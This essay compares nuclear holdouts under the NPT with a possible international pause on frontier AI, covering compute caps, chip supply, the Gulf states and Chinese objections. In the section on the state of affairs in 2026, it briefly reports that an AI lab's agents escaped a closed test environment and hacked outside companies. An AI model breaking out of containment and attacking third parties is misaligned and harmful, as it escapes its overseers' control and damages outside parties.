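# Nuclear holdouts and frontier AI pauses: which dynamics would recur and where the analogy fails

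## Nuclear holdouts and what an AI pause would ask of states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear arms. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, and nearly every state now belongs to it. A few states that could build a bomb stayed outside, some for two decades and some to this day. They were holdouts, meaning states or firms that have the relevant capability but do not accept the agreement, and so break no promise by carrying on.

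Proposals to restrain frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face the same difficulty. People who want a pause, an agreed halt or limit on developing more capable models, often cite the nuclear precedent. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, points out that many nations have nuclear weapons and none has used one in war since 1945. The NPT is a closer precedent than this record of non-use because it restricts building, as a pause would. The NPT has lasted more than fifty years with several holdouts, but it is much less clear that an AI pause could last with even one.

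### The bargain in the NPT

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two classes by date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. The date is fixed in practice, because changing it would require a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

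The two classes then exchange promises:

1. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons (Article II). They also accept safeguards, which are IAEA inspections and accounting to show that nuclear material does not go into weapons, on all the material in their peaceful programmes (Article III).
2. In return they keep the right to civil nuclear energy, and members who can help them with equipment, materials and know-how undertake to do so (Article IV).
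3. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state to get them (Article I). All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament (Article VI).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain is lopsided. Article II bans non-nuclear states from acquiring nuclear weapons from the day they join, while Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament negotiations. The treaty also doesn't require safeguards in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

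Article X also lets a member leave on three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council. The notice must state the "extraordinary events" that have endangered the country's supreme interests, and the member decides for itself whether such events have occurred.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry-into-force clause matters for holdouts. The treaty took effect once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other signatories had ratified it. The negotiators did not require ratification by France or China, which already had the bomb.

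### Who stayed outside

The joining dates below come from the Dutch government's register of members, Overheid.nl's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The three states that have never joined have blank entries in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Membership* (2015).

| State | Outside the treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1970–1992 | Already armed; joined as a nuclear-weapon state |
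| China | 1970–1992 | Already armed; joined as a nuclear-weapon state |
| South Africa | 1970–1991 | Built a few bombs, dismantled them, joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state |
| Argentina | 1970–1995 | Built no bomb; joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state |
| Brazil | 1970–1998 | Built no bomb; joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state |
| India | 1970 to now | Tested in 1974 and 1998; armed |
| Pakistan | 1970 to now | Tested in 1998; armed |
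| Israel | 1970 to now | Widely believed to be armed; has never confirmed it |
| North Korea | Joined 1985, left 2003 | Tested from 2006; armed |

Early reluctance did not reliably predict which states would stay out of the treaty. When the UN General Assembly voted on it in 1968, four states voted against and 21 abstained, including France, India, Argentina and Brazil, according to the IAEA's record. All 25 except India later joined. Pakistan and Israel neither opposed the treaty nor abstained, but they have never joined. Slow ratification was also common among states that signed. West Germany and Italy ratified in 1975, Japan in 1976 and Switzerland in 1977. Most of the latecomers had no weapons programme, so their delay did the treaty little harm. Here, a state counts as a holdout only if it is capable of building nuclear weapons and has not signed the treaty.

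A holdout differs from a cheater, which is a member that secretly breaks the agreement. India is a holdout because it never signed the NPT, so its 1974 nuclear test did not violate the treaty. The current example of a cheater is Iran, a member since 1970 that the IAEA's board has found in breach of its safeguards agreement. That finding does not establish that Iran built a weapon, and Iran's delegate to this year's NPT conference dismissed the claim that the country had been two weeks from having one.

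North Korea is a leaver. It joined the treaty in 1985 but, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, never came into compliance, so it was a cheater first. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that only one day of the three-month notice period remained, because it had given notice in the 1990s and suspended it on the last day. Most governments did not accept this argument. The usual view, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies records, is that North Korea's membership ended on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement.

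The distinction between cheaters, holdouts and leavers matters because the remedies differ. Inspectors can catch a cheater because it has agreed to let them in, but a holdout has no such obligation. A leaver can spend years in the treaty collecting technology and then withdraw with at most three months' notice.

The regime that these states failed to defeat is legally intact but in poor shape politically. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which left out North Korea, counted 190 in 2015. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 and meet about every five years to review it. The eleventh review conference closed on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had.

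*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on keeping a line in the final draft saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. A paragraph on North Korea was also removed, apparently because Russia objected. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The conference failed over a dispute between two treaty members, one of them suspected of cheating. India and Pakistan had little to do with it, and Israel was involved because of the attacks on Iran rather than its refusal to sign the treaty. So the claim that holdouts did not defeat the NPT holds up reasonably well, though the treaty is under heavy strain from other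 causes.

### What a pause on AI could mean

People use "pause" for at least three different arrangements, and each would ask something different of a state.

The easiest to write into law is a compute cap. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, and engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A cap sets the largest number of FLOP that anyone may spend on training one model. The most developed example is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the building of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published it in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members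 of its executive council, and it could stay in force for decades. Its main limits are numbers:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval, and inspectors check that it uses only approved methods.
- Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) must keep it in a monitored facility.

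An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and perhaps half that in a real training run. At half speed, sixteen of them would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. The owner of a small private cluster could therefore pass the lower threshold undetected.

The cap is strict enough that two models anyone could already download in 2025 exceeded it several times over. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The ban applies to new training, so people could keep using existing models.

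A cap on compute alone would also become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate at which the compute required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years and would need no approval. The draft therefore also bans research that would make frontier training more efficient, a far more intrusive demand on governments than counting chips. Scher and colleagues concede that such bans are normally a bad idea but think this one is necessary.

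A second kind of pause starts when models reach a stated level of ability. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, a pause starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

The newest version comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), whose *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. Under this proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a concrete milestone.

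It is difficult to agree on how to measure prediction error. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens (words or pieces of words) than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 700 units, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their average errors per token are 0.70 and 0.56, so the second model looks much closer to the limit, or past it, even though the two are equally capable. Measuring error per character would fix this problem, but it would not help if a developer declined to publish the figure, and a holdout would have no reason to publish it.

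The loosest arrangement is pacing, a slowdown that lets progress continue. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, means something closer to a procedural rule, under which companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model and outside evaluators confirm that they have. For a state deciding whether to join, pacing differs greatly from a halt because the state can keep advancing and may keep its lead, instead of stopping while any holdout catches up. However, it also continues towards the technology it fears.

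### Where matters stand in December 2026

No international pause exists. What exists is a run of appeals, most of them for pacing and many from people who build the models.

Calls to pause or slow AI go back at least to 2023. In late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July 2026. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the number of signatures at 1,224, all from employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei and Pachocki. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum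 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

The letter is milder than its reception suggests. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they do not ask any company to slow down now. They want to be able to pause later, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

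Amodei went further in two essays. One of them, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published in September, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a more capable swarm of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

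Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turns this into an outline for legislation, with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In the same essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The first reason is about holdouts, and it loses much of its force if the authoritarian states stop too. Amodei seems to accept this. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but doubts that it would last.

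Governments have done less. In September, several leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls and asked for practical measures in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence. The United States has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline would not limit anyone's AI training.

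### When a nuclear pattern should recur

Since there is no AI pause to observe, any forecast about its holdouts has to rely on evidence from other cases. Something that happened in the nuclear order because of a particular condition should recur under a pause only where that condition also holds for AI. For example, France's decision to join the NPT after 22 years outside it is not, by itself, a reason to expect that a state outside an AI agreement would eventually join.

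The NPT divided states into two classes by setting a cutoff date and letting states that already had nuclear weapons keep them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would create a similar division, although it looks fairer because it has no such date and applies one cap to every country. It stops new training above 10^24 FLOP but leaves existing models in use. A country whose firms had trained large models before the agreement would therefore keep them, while a country without such firms could never lawfully train equivalent ones. It is reasonable to expect this to cause the kind of resentment the NPT produced.

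The NPT's tolerance of outsiders is harder to apply to an AI pause. Its negotiators could start without France and China because they aimed to keep the number of nuclear powers small, and two existing arsenals did not defeat that aim. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They argue that a halt must cover all countries because anyone who builds it, anywhere, endangers everyone. If they are right about the danger, a pause could not tolerate any holdout able to build superintelligence.

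## How many states and firms could stay outside

Only states and firms with the means to build a restricted technology can be holdouts. About thirty states have had at least some of the means to make a nuclear bomb. Two states and roughly a dozen firms have the means to build frontier AI today, but an agreement that also forbids much smaller models would have thousands of potential holdouts.

### States that could have built a bomb

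The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material for it. Enrichment plants produce highly enriched uranium, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Researchers call the ability to make a bomb "nuclear latency", and many treat owning either kind of plant as the best sign of it.

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists 241 such plants in 31 countries from 1939 to 2012, based on a search of the public record. Only ten of those countries acquired nuclear weapons.

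Thirty-one is a generous count, because it includes states such as Yugoslavia that could make plutonium only on a laboratory scale. Fuhrmann's later book counts these states separately. According to Lodgaard's review of it, thirteen countries could make only grams of material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb but did not arm, and ten armed. By this stricter test, about twenty states have been able to build a bomb, and half of them did. Looser tests give far higher totals. Sixty-nine countries have built a research reactor, and in 2004 the head of the IAEA spoke of forty states capable of making weapons.

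Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, finds that 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and ten ended up with deliverable weapons. The number of countries with plants is also 31, by coincidence.

Forecasters in the early 1960s expected many more nuclear powers than emerged. In a debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003); five did. As president in March 1963, he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and up to 25 later (Gard, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). In 1970 there were still five, or six with Israel. Yusuf remarks in *Nuclear Futures* (2016) that few subjects in international security have been studied so much and forecast so poorly.

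Kennedy's numbers look better as a forecast of how many countries could build a bomb. In 1987, the peak year, 22 countries were running enrichment or reprocessing plants. The mistake was to assume that most countries able to build a bomb would do so.

Counting the developers able to build frontier AI is a better guide to likely holdouts than counting nuclear-capable states was. Two thirds of those states stopped short of a weapon, which would have cost them a lot and earned them nothing. A firm with enough chips to train a large model usually trains one, because it can sell the results. So the number of capable developers is probably close to the number already trying to build frontier AI.

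### Who can train near the frontier

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and chips, lists 33 models from before mid-2025 that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the level at which the European Union's AI Act treats a model as a possible systemic risk. They come from twelve developers:

- seven American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection
- three Chinese: ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei
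- France's Mistral
- Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company

Many of these figures are rough. Where a developer published too little, Epoch AI estimated the figure from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of about two on average. Epoch AI also found 22 more models that might belong on the list.

OpenAI's GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and by late 2026 that level is well short of the frontier. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading models grows four to five times a year, though it has little data after early 2025. If that pace has held, the largest training runs of late 2026 use several times 10^27 FLOP.

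Since developers now seldom publish such figures, the number of chips they use is a better guide. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, meaning computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
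| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Together these five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI finds that the American firms Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world total. Most of the chips that anyone could use to break a pause therefore belong to companies subject to American law.

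AI computing power is just as unevenly divided among countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and that these made up about a third of the country's total. That total would be about two million, only slightly more than OpenAI's.

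Chinese firms have stayed within months of the leading American models despite that much smaller stock. The United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute as of August 2026, according to a chart by Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

A fair count for late 2026 is therefore about a dozen firms: the five American developers in the table, the six Chinese firms that Epoch AI treats as that country's leaders, and one or two others such as Mistral. A dozen is nearer the top of the range than the middle, because not all six Chinese firms could assemble enough chips for the very largest training run.

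Two capable states should be easier to bring together than twenty, but these two, the United States and China, are rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals when they backed the NPT, yet each kept its arsenal and gained from preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons. In a frontier AI pause, the United States and China would mainly be restraining themselves.

### Why so few can make the chips

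Many of the states with enrichment or reprocessing plants built them without foreign help. No state makes leading AI chips on its own, because a few companies in different countries dominate each step of production.

American firms design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading designs. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. This memory comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

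Even China, with plenty of money and engineers, has struggled to replace this chain. American export controls keep out the advanced lithography machines, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its estimated output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

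Huawei's chip output depends on foreign memory, which it stockpiled and smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's model projects that the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank that wants to keep the export controls, similarly put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, using assumptions it considered very generous to Huawei.

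These percentages can mislead about whether China could be a holdout, because a holdout needs to train only one dangerous model and can do that without matching Nvidia's sales. At the speed used in the cost example below, 880,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 33 days. In practice it would take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature, half of the chips are meant for running models rather than training them, and customers across China want the chips for other work. Still, a government that gathered one year of Huawei's output in one place could probably do a training run that only the largest American laboratories could have attempted in 2025.

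### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy for very large data centres but no chip industry of their own. Almost all of their AI depends on American technology and US government permission.

The UAE is further along. In May 2025 it announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The core of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, is building with American partners. It will use Nvidia's GB300 chips, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. The first 200 megawatts are expected to start in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

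At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. At that ratio, the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would support about 180,000. The full campus would support about 4.6 million, more than twice China's total at the end of 2025. Newer chips would raise both estimates.

Saudi Arabia's plans are about as large, but its firm orders are smaller. Humain, a government-backed company, said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain for xAI. The programme that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026 covers about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, to be deployed in phases from the end of this year. Larger deployments are due to start in mid-2027.

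Both countries have needed licences from the US Commerce Department. In November 2025 it authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to G42 and Humain. On 10 July 2026, Washington let the UAE government and approved companies buy AI chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American firms operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The department's reasons were mostly strategic. Freifeld reports that it cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's role during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February, and Emirati investments in the United States worth over $1 trillion.

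According to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), the exemption lets G42 buy as many advanced chips as it likes, provided it becomes an American company within nine months. Critics of the deal fear that G42 will rent the computing power to China. If G42 comes under American law, a pause that bound American firms would presumably bind it too, and the UAE would lose its most likely way of staying outside.

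US policy could also change. Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia's dealings with Gulf rulers, left the company in November 2026, and members of Congress have used the upheaval to push for tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts, but with more checks on who uses the chips. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, is more hopeful for the region and thinks the American uncertainty could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

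The Gulf governments' goals for AI matter as much as what they own. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export for the UAE. A country that earns money by running models for customers could accept a ban on training bigger ones, since existing models would still need data centres. Running models already used about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. But a pause elsewhere would create demand for a place where training was still legal, and the Gulf states would be well equipped to meet it.

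Whether either country could train a frontier model if its suppliers objected depends on how "frontier" is defined. Epoch AI estimates that Saudi Aramco's Metabrain model took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, eleven times the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. By that estimate, a Saudi state company has already completed a training run that the agreement would forbid.

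A larger run would need the newer chips. If a GB300 does the work of about three H100s, 35,000 GB300s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month and 10^27 in nearly ten months. Chips already delivered would keep working after a supplier cut off further sales. But the government would have to take over clusters from its American partners, run them with its own engineers and do without replacements, while relying on the United States for protection against Iran. It might be able to train one model near the 2025 frontier, but it could not keep up after that if the leaders were still multiplying their compute every year.

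The Gulf states are therefore unlikely to hold out against a pause that Washington supports and enforces. If Washington stays out, they will probably stay out with it.

### How the count depends on the cap

If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, slightly below the half speed assumed earlier, it does 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, then takes about 700,000 chip-hours and costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Each step up in the table multiplies the cost by ten. The last column is a rough judgement.

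| Cap (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Who could break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $1.4 million | 320 | Thousands of firms, universities and government agencies |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million | 3,200 | Hundreds of firms and most rich states |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million | 32,000 | A few dozen firms and states, including the UAE |
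| 10^27 | 700 million | $1.4 billion | 320,000 | About a dozen firms, nearly all American or Chinese |

The price of $2 an hour is a round number and probably a little low. Epoch AI reported in May that rents for AI chips had risen by about 30% this year. At $2.60 an hour, the 10^24 FLOP run would cost $1.8 million. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of a 10^23 FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, compared with $140,000 by the method used here. Neither correction would change any row of the table by close to a factor of ten.

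The figure of thousands for the lowest cap is easy to justify, because at least six million running H100-equivalents were outside the five leading laboratories at the end of 2025. Divided into groups of 320, they could carry out almost 19,000 training runs of 10^24 FLOP at once. China's entire stock of chips at that time would have been enough for six simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP.

A minimal nuclear weapons programme around 1960 cost perhaps $140–180 million up to the first test, or $1.5–2 billion in today's money. That is close to the price of a single 10^27 FLOP training run. A cap at that level would therefore restrict something about as expensive as what the NPT restricted, while a cap at 10^24 FLOP would restrict runs a thousand times cheaper.

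But the price of one training run understates what a developer must spend to lead. OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than the final training of its models. A follower that copies known methods can skip many of those experiments, so the table's figures reflect a late holdout's costs better than a pioneer's.

A high cap keeps the list of possible violators short only for a while. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of training roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1.4 billion to train today would cost about $1.4 million in five years, which the thousands in the table's first row could afford. By contrast, the number of states with enrichment or reprocessing plants has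 been roughly constant since the early 1970s.

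## Why capable states refuse to join

Most states that could have built a bomb did without one and signed the NPT. A few refused, for reasons that overlap with why states want nuclear weapons at all. In the 1990s most policymakers thought it obvious that states arm when an enemy threatens them and no ally will reliably protect them. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, agreed that this security model explains some cases but found that two other models often do better. In the domestic politics model, nuclear scientists, officers and politicians push for a weapons programme because it brings them money, prestige or votes, and foreign threats help them win support for it. In the norms model, leaders want the bomb because it marks their country as a great power, though restraint can bring the same prestige once opinion has turned against the bomb.

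Each model also offers a reason to refuse the treaty. Under the security model, the NPT lets neighbouring states forgo nuclear weapons together. Each would prefer to be the only nuclear power in its region but accepts a region with none because it knows it probably won't be the only one. A state whose enemy already has the bomb gains little from that deal. Under the domestic model, signing lets inspectors into laboratories whose managers don't want them there. Under the norms model, a state that joins as a non-nuclear member accepts a lower rank than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

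France is Sagan's main example of a state that built the bomb for status. The Soviet Union threatened West Germany, Italy and several other European states about as much as it threatened France, and they were capable of building a bomb but did not. When a strategist sent Charles de Gaulle a book on French nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

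### India and the charge of discrimination

India is the most useful case for AI because it had all three motives and its reasoning is documented. It lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. In the secret *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) wrote that China's intentions were "obviously hostile" and that China would not be signing. The treaty would therefore have restricted India without restricting its nuclear-armed neighbour.

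Yet India did not behave much like a frightened state. Sagan notes that it did not start a crash programme after the Chinese test, although it could probably have had a bomb by the late 1960s, and that it never consistently sought protection from a nuclear power. Instead, its elite argued over whether to build a bomb. Prime Minister Shastri thought it too expensive, while Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed he could build one in 18 months. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives of any kind and stopped the preparations.

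Indira Gandhi consulted a few advisers and scientists when she approved India's 1974 nuclear test. The defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision ten days before the explosion and the foreign minister two days before. Public support for Gandhi, which had been at a low point, rose by a third in the following month. Sagan takes this as evidence for domestic motives but admits that nobody knows why she agreed. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* replies that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms, so neither can replace the security model. This seems to explain India's wish to keep the nuclear option open, but it does not explain the ten-year wait before the test.

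In public, India objected mainly that the NPT was unfair, because its inspections and limits on weapons applied only to the non-nuclear states. According to the Government of India's *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, a paper for parliament after the 1998 tests, India and other non-aligned countries had proposed a different bargain in 1965, in which the nuclear powers would give up their arsenals and other countries would not acquire any. Singh (1998), an adviser to the prime minister, made the best-known version of the complaint in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Singh asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in India's hands if they make the five permanent members of the Security Council safer. Singh thought the 1995 decision to extend the NPT indefinitely made matters worse, because it made a temporary inequality permanent.

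Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, examined the Indian files from April 1968 and concluded that India's talk of principle covered a decision made on national interest. The evidence is fairly strong. M. A. Husain, India's representative at the disarmament talks, privately thought it hard to justify putting disarmament measures into a treaty against the spread of weapons, but advised keeping up the argument to justify not signing. Husain also wanted to play down the Chinese threat, partly because the nuclear powers might respond by offering India better guarantees. Haksar told the delegation to vote for any amendment that strengthened disarmament and then explain that it did not go far enough; it was "safe to predict" that none would.

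India's fairness objection was probably both a real grievance and a convenient one. India was an original party to the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons, which apply the same prohibition to every member, even though it possessed chemical weapons. In 1998 it was preparing to submit a plan to destroy them. This is some evidence that the grievance was real, though the comparison is imperfect because these weapons mattered less to India than the nuclear option did. But Gandhi had also warned parliament that refusing to sign might cost the country foreign aid, and an appeal to equal treatment made that cost easier to defend.

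### China's response in 2026

China once condemned the NPT as discriminatory, and it made a similar complaint about the September calls for pacing. Amodei published the first of his two essays on 12 September. Within two days the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony, according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

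The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. The harsher claims in the Global Times article that reports his remark, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), come from Chinese analysts. One of them, Ma Jihua, voiced the follower's suspicion that a leader who finds it harder to stay in front wants "everyone else to slow down".

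The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's essay also urged Washington to tighten chip export controls on China and to crack down on distillation by Chinese laboratories, in which one model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one. To Beijing, the offer looked like a slowdown for the leader combined with tighter restrictions on the follower.

Some Chinese objections concern the danger itself. Eric Xu, Huawei's chairman, said that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report and should build faster (Stan, 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). Under this argument, unlike Ma's, Chinese developers could change their minds when their models become more capable.

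The fullest Chinese reply came on 2 December, at a forum that three universities organised in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, and proposed regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety rules and continued innovation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was more worried, warning that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it.

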